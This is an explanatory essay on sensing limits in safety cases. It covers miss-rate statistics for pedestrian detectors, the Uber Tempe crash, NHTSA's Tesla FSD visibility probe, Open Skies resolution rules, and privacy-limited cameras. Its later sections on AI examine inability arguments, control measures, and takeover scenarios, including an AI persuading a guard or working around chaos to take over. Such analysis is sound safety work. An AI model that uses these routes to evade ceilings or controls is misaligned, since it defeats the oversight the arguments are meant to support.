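To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 4,700 if the detector misses one. They need that many for each condition in which the developer makes the claim. Testing every combination of three contrast levels, three visibility levels and four size groups would take about 108,000 encounters without a miss, which is too many for most developers.

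A pooled result can hide gaps in the test data. Suppose the detector finds everyone in 3,000 encounters, but only 60 of those encounters were at low contrast. The results bound the average miss rate at 0.1%, but they bound the miss rate at low contrast only at 5%. Sorting the results by distance and contrast shows this weakness.

The signal calculation shows which conditions need the most trials. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians have barely enough contrast at 27 m and that the detector misses 1 in 50 of them, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. Overall, it misses about 1 in 2,000. In 1,000 encounters chosen at random, testers would have a 61% chance of seeing no misses. If they used all 1,000 to test low-contrast pedestrians, they could expect 20 misses, enough to start finding out why the detector fails.

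To turn these results into an overall miss rate, the analyst weights each condition by how often it occurs on the road, which can be estimated from ordinary driving. From a log of 3,000 pedestrians, an analyst could estimate a 2% share to within about half a percentage point. A human can drive while the car collects this log, and the data remain useful after a new software release. However, the log must include people the detector missed, so collecting it requires another sensor or careful human labeling. Road driving then has to establish less than in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, because the track trials measure the miss rates and the road data only have to show how often known conditions occur and reveal unexpected ones.

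Developers should keep some trials for conditions that look easy, because a detector that finds people at 2 K may still miss them at 10 K, where detection should be easier. For example, Lenhard and colleagues' drone detector missed more of the largest drones than of the medium-sized ones.

Track trials also tend to resemble one another. Suppose testers make 3,000 runs with 30 mannequins, each appearing 100 times. If results for the same mannequin have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials is roughly

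3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275.

With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would then be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Adding mannequins, outfits and backgrounds would help much more than repeating runs with the same ones.

Each trial is more informative if testers record the distance at which the car confirmed the person, as well as whether it passed. A detector that usually confirms the child at 45 m has a large margin, while one that usually confirms at 29 m is close to failing. A drop in this distance after a software update would reveal a problem in far fewer than 3,000 trials. The margin does not prove a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, because the rare failures may have a different cause from the ordinary variation in distance.

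Simulation can help test what the car does after detection. Salay and colleagues suggest inserting detection errors at random into simulated drives and counting how many drives end in a crash. This does not require realistic camera images, because the simulator only has to model the car's response to missing information.

### Combining prior evidence with test results

The count of 3,000 encounters does not reflect anything the developer knew before testing, such as the results of an earlier software release. Bayesian methods use this knowledge to set a starting probability that the claim is true, then update that probability with the test results.

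The difficulty lies in choosing the starting probability. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one judgment and assumes the worst about everything else. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In a simple version, suppose that engineers have confidence θ that the miss rate is no higher than a demanding target ε, and want to show that it is no higher than p. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence is at least

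θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The formula assumes that a good detector only just meets the target ε and that a bad one is only slightly worse than p. These are the assumptions under which clean test results provide the least reassurance. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, the method gives:

| Confidence before testing that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Encounters without a miss needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
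|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,330 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Well-founded confidence of 90% would save more than two-thirds of the testing. The last row shows the main objection to the method. A team that is confident enough at the start does not have to test at all, and teams tend to be confident in their own designs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had already argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that tests without failures can justify claims of extreme reliability only for someone who believed in nearly that level of reliability before the tests.

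Other critics doubt that numbers can represent confidence in a whole safety argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and showed that the methods can produce implausible results. They found little evidence that the methods work in practice and recommended further validation before using them to approve critical systems.

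Sensor physics gives little support for a high starting confidence, because it only sets an upper limit on how well the system can perceive. Trials of earlier releases are more relevant if the developer can explain why the new release should behave similarly.

If an information bound based on sensor physics shows that at least 1% of people in some condition are undetectable, the starting probability of a miss rate below 1% in that condition should be zero. Tests can also expose a faulty bound. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 830 encounters without a miss would be about 1 in 4,000, so such a result would be a strong reason to recheck the sensor model.

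The critics are right that a Bayesian result should not replace the plain count. In a sensible safety case, the developer reports both, and people outside the development team set the starting confidence before they see any results. The developer can then use the Bayesian calculation to plan tests without making approval depend on it.

### Tempe: a pedestrian the sensors had registered

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 s before impact, and its lidar shortly afterwards.

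The car was then some 110 m away, travelling at about 71 km/h. With a 0.5 s delay and hard braking, it needed 38 m to stop, so the sensors had provided almost three times the required range.

The failure came later, in the software, which classified Herzberg alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not infer that she was crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 s before impact but delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

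In the argument for our thermal camera, the equivalent failure would make the demonstrated-range claim false even though the recorded-signal claim was still true. Testers who noted only when the sensors first registered a person would have given the Uber car a range of 110 m. Trials of the complete car, with someone pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, could have exposed the problem.

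The Tempe crash also shows why developers should not run every trial near the physical limit. Herzberg was well within range of the radar and lidar, so she would have counted as an easy case in a test plan based only on signal strength. Developers need some trials that combine strong signals with unusual behavior.

### Checking the conditions while driving

The safety case holds only while the road matches the analysis. A car can measure many of the conditions that make a miss likely, even when nobody is there. The signal calculation suggests what to check:

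- **Thermal contrast.** The camera measures the temperature of the road and walls ahead. If they are within 2 K of typical clothing temperatures, the recorded-signal claim may no longer hold.
- **Blur.** The edges of poles and signs should look as sharp as they did at calibration. If they don't, the lens may be dirty or out of focus.
- **Noise.** An image of the closed shutter shows how much the pixels vary when the scene is uniform.
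- **Visibility.** The contrast of fixed objects should fade with distance at the rate expected in clear air.
- **Detection range.** The car can record how far away it first confirms other road users. If adults in open view regularly appear at 30 m instead of 48 m, it should slow down.

A network's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks because blur can reduce its accuracy faster than its confidence, as it did in the simulated windscreen tests.

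The monitor's errors count toward the 0.1% failure allowance that the main claim leaves for everything except the detector. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in conditions too poor for the camera, and that the detector misses 20% of people in those conditions. Without a monitor, these misses would amount to 0.2% of all encounters, twice the allowance. If the monitor recognizes half of the poor conditions and the car slows down enough, the remaining misses use up the full allowance. If it recognizes 95%, they use a tenth of it.

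False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it also reports poor conditions 1% of the time when conditions are good, about half of its slowdowns are unnecessary. A developer may be tempted to raise the alarm threshold to reduce them, but the monitor would then miss more poor conditions.

The monitor must also work quickly. Suppose the car enters a fog bank at 59 km/h and the monitor takes 2 s to detect it. By then the car has traveled 33 m, more than the distance it needs to stop. Slowing to 30 km/h at 4 m/s² takes another 25 m. A monitor that detects fading contrast ahead could start braking earlier than one that detects fog only once it surrounds the car.

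Checks can continue after a drive. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. An indicator for the thermal camera could be the share of pedestrians the car first confirmed at less than the required range. Each such confirmation is evidence against the demonstrated-range claim, even if no crash followed.

### Tesla and the failure to recognize poor visibility

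The US regulator NHTSA is investigating how degraded sensing affects Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. It opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust.

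The alleged defect is in how the cars monitor their cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, this software did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

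Tesla has since updated the software, starting work on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of what a sensing-limit argument should contain. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Where conditions vary in severity, Tesla has to state the visibility or fog density for each distance. Tesla also has to say how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver, and which conditions the system cannot recognize.

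In its letter, NHTSA also asks how changes that reduced unnecessary braking affected the rate of missed detections, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla must provide material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

For each crash, investigators would still need to determine whether glare had erased the vehicle ahead from the recording. If it had, no detector could have found the vehicle in those images, and the car should have slowed down or warned the driver earlier. If the vehicle was still distinguishable, the detector also failed. Tesla has said that reading photon counts directly from the sensor eliminates the degradation from glare. The agency asked for tests of this method and an assessment of whether it would have helped in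 each crash.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. In early December the investigation was apparently still open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首* (试驾备忘录, 2026), the most recent account, is an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site and reports no decision on whether FSD has a defect.

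## Sensing limits as capability ceilings for AI systems

Although a car must detect enough to be safe, some other systems are acceptable only if they cannot detect certain things. Governments set such limits on sensing long before anyone considered them for AI.

### The Open Skies Treaty

In 1992, members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that lets each of them fly unarmed aircraft over the others' territory and photograph military sites. The observed countries did not want to reveal every detail, so *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) limits how sharp the images from each type of sensor can be. *Open Skies*, a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains the reasons for these limits.

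| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | Why the negotiators included it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 cm | Analysts can tell types of land vehicle apart |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | Russia objected to a broader category of electronic sensors |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | It works in the long, dark northern winter |
| Radar | 3 m | It works at night and through cloud, but cannot reliably detect single vehicles |

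The 30 cm figure was ambiguous. Aerial photographers usually measure resolution as the width of a dark bar plus the gap beside it. The treaty's commission counted only the bar, so its 30 cm is 60 cm by the usual definition. Many participants were disappointed that the images would be only half as sharp as they had expected, though analysts can still tell a truck from a tank.

A camera records finer detail when it flies lower, so the limit on resolution becomes a minimum flying height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter. To find this height, an aircraft photographs a target with 19 pairs of black bars, which range in width from 50 cm down to 6.25 cm. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair that he or she can separate. The organizers discard the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight.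 The minimum height is then

H_min = (1/n) × Σ Hᵢ × (30 cm/Lᵢ) × (0.4/Kᵢ)^0.45,

where n is the number of pictures (at least five), Hᵢ is the height for picture i, Lᵢ is the width of the narrowest bars the inspectors could separate, and Kᵢ is the contrast of the target in the picture. Suppose that from 2,000 m the inspectors can separate bars 25 cm wide, at a contrast of 0.5. The camera then has to stay above about 2,170 m. If haze had reduced the contrast to 0.3 and the inspectors had still separated the same bars, the minimum would be about 2,730 m, because the camera would record more on a clear day.

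The measurement is approximate. Each pair of bars is 11% narrower than the one before, and in practice the parties accept any resolution from 25 to 35 cm. A country that needs to hide a detail should therefore assume the cameras resolve 25 cm.

Other rules stop the crew from getting around the limit. The sensors have covers that only someone outside the aircraft can remove, and the crew may not carry equipment for collecting other signals or transmit images during the flight. The observed country can insist on supplying the aircraft, a right that mattered to Soviet officers who feared hidden sensors. Before a new aircraft enters service, inspectors from other countries may examine it for up to three days and receive the measured MTF curve of each camera lens. The treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* bars the aircraft from observation flights if the inspectors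 cannot agree on a certification report.

The limit is empirical because it depends on what ten people can tell apart by eye. Software that combined several overlapping pictures might recover more detail. This weakness was acceptable in the treaty because slightly sharper pictures of a tank depot would do little harm. The treaty's main strength is that the inspectors come from countries with a reason to find violations.

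### Commercial satellites and low-resolution cameras

The US government also limits the images that American satellite companies may sell. Until 2014, each pixel in a black-and-white image had to cover at least 50 cm on the ground, and the government then lowered this minimum to 25 cm. Under rules from 2020, a company faces few restrictions if customers can already buy similar images from abroad. A 1997 law applies the same principle to images of Israel. American companies could sell these only at 2 m or coarser until 2020, when regulators reduced the limit to 40 cm.

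Regulators relaxed these limits as foreign satellites improved, because limiting one seller does not stop buyers from going to another. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, customers can buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 cm, finer than the Open Skies Treaty allows its aircraft. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. At 25 cm, a person seen from above covers about two pixels by one, which is too coarse to show a face but fine enough to show a crowd or a car in a driveway.

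Some manufacturers use low resolution to protect privacy indoors. Thermal sensors that count people or detect falls may have only 8 × 8 pixels. As with Gichoya and colleagues' 4 × 4 X-rays, the pixel count does not prove that the sensor hides anything, because even an image this small can hold more than the 10 bits needed to identify one person among 1,000.

Experiments on obscured images give more reason to doubt that sensing limits cap what an AI system can do. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained standard neural networks directly on blurred and pixelated images. The networks learned to recognize faces, objects and handwritten digits that these alterations were supposed to hide.

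A stronger method limits what the picture can reveal about any individual. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Face Images* (2005), Elaine Newton, Latanya Sweeney and Bradley Malin replaced each face in a collection with the average of k similar faces, so that k people share one picture. If k is 10 and each person appears only once, no software, however good, can pick the right person from the picture more than a tenth of the time. Clothing or the time of the recording can still identify someone.

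### Inability arguments for AI models

Developers of advanced AI models make a similar claim when they argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this inability argument as one of four arguments that a model is safe. The other three are that control measures would contain a capable model, that the model would not misuse its abilities, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

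*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer starts with risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI to cause harm. The developer then uses each risk model to derive proxy tasks that can be tested safely, chooses the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim. For example, if the risk is that an amateur uses the AI to break into a hospital's network, a proxy task might be to find a flaw in a practice server. The argument fails if the list of risks is incomplete, if an attacker could succeed without being able to do the proxy tasks, or if the tests do not bring out the AI's full ability.

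A model that fails a capability test may still succeed if an attacker tries more times. If the model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 3% on its success rate per attempt, with 95% confidence. But if the true rate is 1%, an attacker who can check each answer has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Better instructions, extra tools or further training could also raise the rate. The tests therefore need to give the model at least as much help as a real attacker would.

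*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, but that developers would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. Developers began to make this change for biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said its model had definitely reached the threshold, but both stopped relying on inability for this risk.

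A sensing limit such as the bound from Majumdar and colleagues does not weaken as models improve. Limits on other kinds of data can be just as firm. For example, if a lock has a random six-digit code and allows three guesses, even the most capable AI has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it by guessing.

Sensing limits cover very few harms. An AI might still get through a locked door by watching someone type the code or persuading a guard to open it. A model that helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon mostly uses knowledge from its training, so restricting its cameras makes little difference. Sensing limits are useful when the harm depends on information that only the sensor could supply, as when a system identifies strangers or listens to a conversation.

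### How much intelligence can infer from a few images

Some writers on AI doubt that limits on data would hold back a far more intelligent system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for this view in the 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars change brightness one at a time, about once a second, and deliver some 4.2 million bits to Earth in a month and a half. People much cleverer than today's spend years on the message. They work out that it shows a two-dimensional picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and further pictures let them infer the laws of physics there. Eventually they outwit the senders, for whom only a few days have passed.

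Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, since one additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and data uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he argues that this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

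An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 × 480 pixels contains about 7 million bits, far more than a physicist needs to write down the equations of general relativity. As with the 8 × 8 thermal sensor, the size of the image does not rule out the inference, in this case inferring general relativity from webcam frames.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023) that the bits don't contain the relevant information. Gravity between two apples is far too weak for a webcam to show. By Newton's law, two 0.1 kg apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If they floated freely for 10 seconds, each would move about 1.3 nanometers. If each pixel covers 1 mm, that is about a millionth of a pixel, several hundred times smaller than the smallest movements of the chip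 bag from which Davis and colleagues recovered speech. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force between the apples. Averaging many videos might not help, because the apples could change the airflow in a way that always pushes them together.

The apples visibly fall, but many theories explain that. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. To choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's, astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of the sun's bending of starlight, which is 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

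titotal adds that more frames soon stop helping, since the 2,001st frame of a falling apple reveals almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. The essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass also came from computer graphics software that simulates neither theory of gravity. A viewer who deduced general relativity from them would have deduced it from images that it did not produce.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would have general relativity among its hypotheses, while titotal argues against giving the theory a fairly high probability. A mind fluent in the right mathematics might well consider the theory before seeing an apple. But if two theories predict the same three frames, those frames cannot be evidence for one over the other. titotal is right about this, and Yudkowsky's own statement of the limit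 implies it.

The limit is less reassuring for real AI systems, as titotal acknowledges, because they start with far more than three frames. A model trained on physics textbooks has already learned general relativity, and it may also have learned what faces, houses and hospital routines look like. Anyone setting a ceiling in a safety case must therefore assume that the AI has all the background knowledge it could have acquired, and limit only what the recording adds.

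### Chaos as a limit on prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so even a precise measurement of the present may reveal little about the future. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast these differences grow when a ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others.

Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small distance db. Because the disk is curved, the ball may hit it at slightly different angles, and the uncertainty in its direction after the bounce is at least 2·db/R. By the time the ball has traveled the distance L to the next disk, the uncertainty in its position has grown to at least

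(2L/R) × db = 5 × db.

After N bounces, the uncertainty is at least 5ᴺ times as large as at the start. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from avoiding this problem by making the ball's starting state more precise.

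Better sensors extend the prediction only slightly. With a measurement accurate to 0.1 mm, the uncertainty stays below the radius of a disk for three bounces. A measurement a million times as accurate adds only eight more bounces. Greater intelligence does not extend the prediction, because the equations are already simple.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities have a ceiling for any intelligence that obeys the laws of physics. AI Impacts' longer *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also mainly by Heninger and Johnson, applies this to stories in which an AI takes over the world through a chain of events that starts with a slight change in someone's tone of voice, because such a plan would at some point depend on something chaotic. They add that even a perfect copy of a brain may stop matching the original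 within a second, so an AI could not rehearse a conversation on an exact simulation of its victim.

Neither argument shows that an AI would be weak. Persuading someone does not require predicting their thoughts exactly, as advertisers demonstrate. AI Impacts lists three further reservations: it is hard to prove that a complicated system is chaotic, engineers can often remove or avoid the chaos, and they can sometimes control it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable.

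*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally well to humans, who manage to plan in a partly chaotic world. To rule out an AI takeover, the argument's defenders would have to show that people have already found nearly everything predictable in the world and that no plan could work around the unpredictable parts. Rapid vibration, for example, can hold a double pendulum upright even though the pendulum is chaotic.

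New measurements also weaken the limit. If a camera measures the pinball's position to within 0.1 mm before every bounce, the uncertainty at the next disk can stay near 0.5 mm, however long the game lasts. The ceiling of 12 bounces applies only to a player who gets no further information after the launch. A safety case that relies on unpredictability has to show that the AI cannot keep observing and correcting its plan.

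### "This camera cannot identify a face at 100 m"

Suppose a town wants to mount the car's thermal camera on a mast to count people in a fenced square 100 m away. The town promises residents that the camera cannot identify their faces. With a 14 mm lens and 17 µm pixels, each pixel covers 12 cm at that distance, so a face 16 cm wide and 24 cm tall spans about 1.3 by 2 pixels.

A common guideline for surveillance cameras calls for 250 pixels per meter for a human operator to identify a stranger. The thermal camera meets this only within 3.3 m. Because the guideline describes what people need, falling far short of it at 100 m does not rule out identification by software.

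The lens sets a firmer limit. At a wavelength of 10 µm, it passes no pattern finer than 8.6 cm per cycle at 100 m, and people's eyes are only about 6 cm apart. Even if software combines many frames, the lens delivers only about 16 independent brightness values from a face-sized area. Suppose each value differs between people by about 0.5 K, and the camera's noise is 0.07 K. If a person's face always had the same temperature pattern, the 16 values could provide up to 46 bits, far more than the 10 needed to pick one of 1,000 residents, so this calculation does not support the town's promise.

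Face temperatures change with weather, exercise and hats. Suppose that each of the 16 values varies by 1 K from day to day for the same person, independently of the others. Each value then provides only 0.16 bits about who the person is, and all 16 together provide 2.6 bits, however many images the camera takes that day. Majumdar and colleagues' theorem then puts a ceiling of 35% on the chance of naming the right resident, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. The ceiling disappears if someone can link recordings of the same person from 30 days.

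The town could instead order a coarser camera, with a lens opening a tenth as wide and pixels ten times as wide. Each pixel then receives about as much radiation as before, but the finest pattern the lens can resolve at 100 m repeats every 86 cm. A pedestrian at that distance is about 1.4 pixels tall, which may be enough for counting people. The camera records at most one value for a face, its overall warmth.

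| Camera | Days that someone can link | Information about identity | Ceiling on naming one of 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2.6 bits | 35% |
| Original | 30 | 25 bits | none |
| Coarse | 1 | 0.16 bits | 4% |
| Coarse | 30 | 1.5 bits | 23% |

The figures for the coarse camera favor an attacker because they assume software can perfectly separate the warmth of the face from that of the clothes and the ground.

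With the coarse camera, the town could make a narrower promise: "From one day's recordings, nobody can pick the right person out of 1,000 residents by the face alone more than 10% of the time." The difference between 4% and 10% is the safety margin. It would cover the error if residents' faces differed by 1 K instead of 0.5 K, which would raise the ceiling to 9.6%. The promise holds under these conditions:

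| Condition | What the town has to do | What would void the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware | Seal the lens and measure its blur with heated bars, as treaty inspectors do with painted ones | A wider lens opening or a replacement camera |
| Fixed distance | Keep people at least 100 m away | A visitor at 10 m, whose face the coarse camera would record as well as the original does at 100 m |
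| All channels counted | Keep out microphones, other cameras and phone signals | A link to the records of a door that opens with personal badges |
| Bounded time | Delete recordings every day and store nothing that connects one day's visitors with the next | A backup that keeps a month of recordings |
| Margin | Survey how much faces differ between people and from day to day | Differences between people of more than about 1 K |
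| An attempt to break it | Pay an outside team to train networks on the coarse images | A success rate above the calculated ceiling |

For the last condition, the team could film 20 volunteers in identical clothes on many days and test its network on 1,000 new encounters. Random guessing would be correct about 50 times. Under the same model of faces, the network could identify at most 18% of encounters with 20 people, or about 180. A result well above 180 would prove the model wrong. A result near 50 would support the promise, but only if the network could also detect a faint artificial cue, such as a small heat pack on one volunteer's forehead. The town should choose a team that benefits if the network succeeds, since the treaty's inspectors had a similar incentive.

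The ceiling depends on the survey as much as on the camera. If a whole face warms and cools together, the pattern within it is more stable than the calculation for the original camera assumes, so the 35% ceiling would be too low. The coarse camera avoids this problem because it records no pattern within the face.

Residents may still misunderstand the promise, because a face is only one way to identify a person. If someone leaves the same house and crosses the square at 7:10 every weekday, a neighbor could identify them even if the camera shows only a warm dot. To promise anonymity, the town would also have to limit what the camera reveals about times and routes, for example by storing only an hourly count of visitors. Even a count can reveal who was there if only one person has a key to the square.
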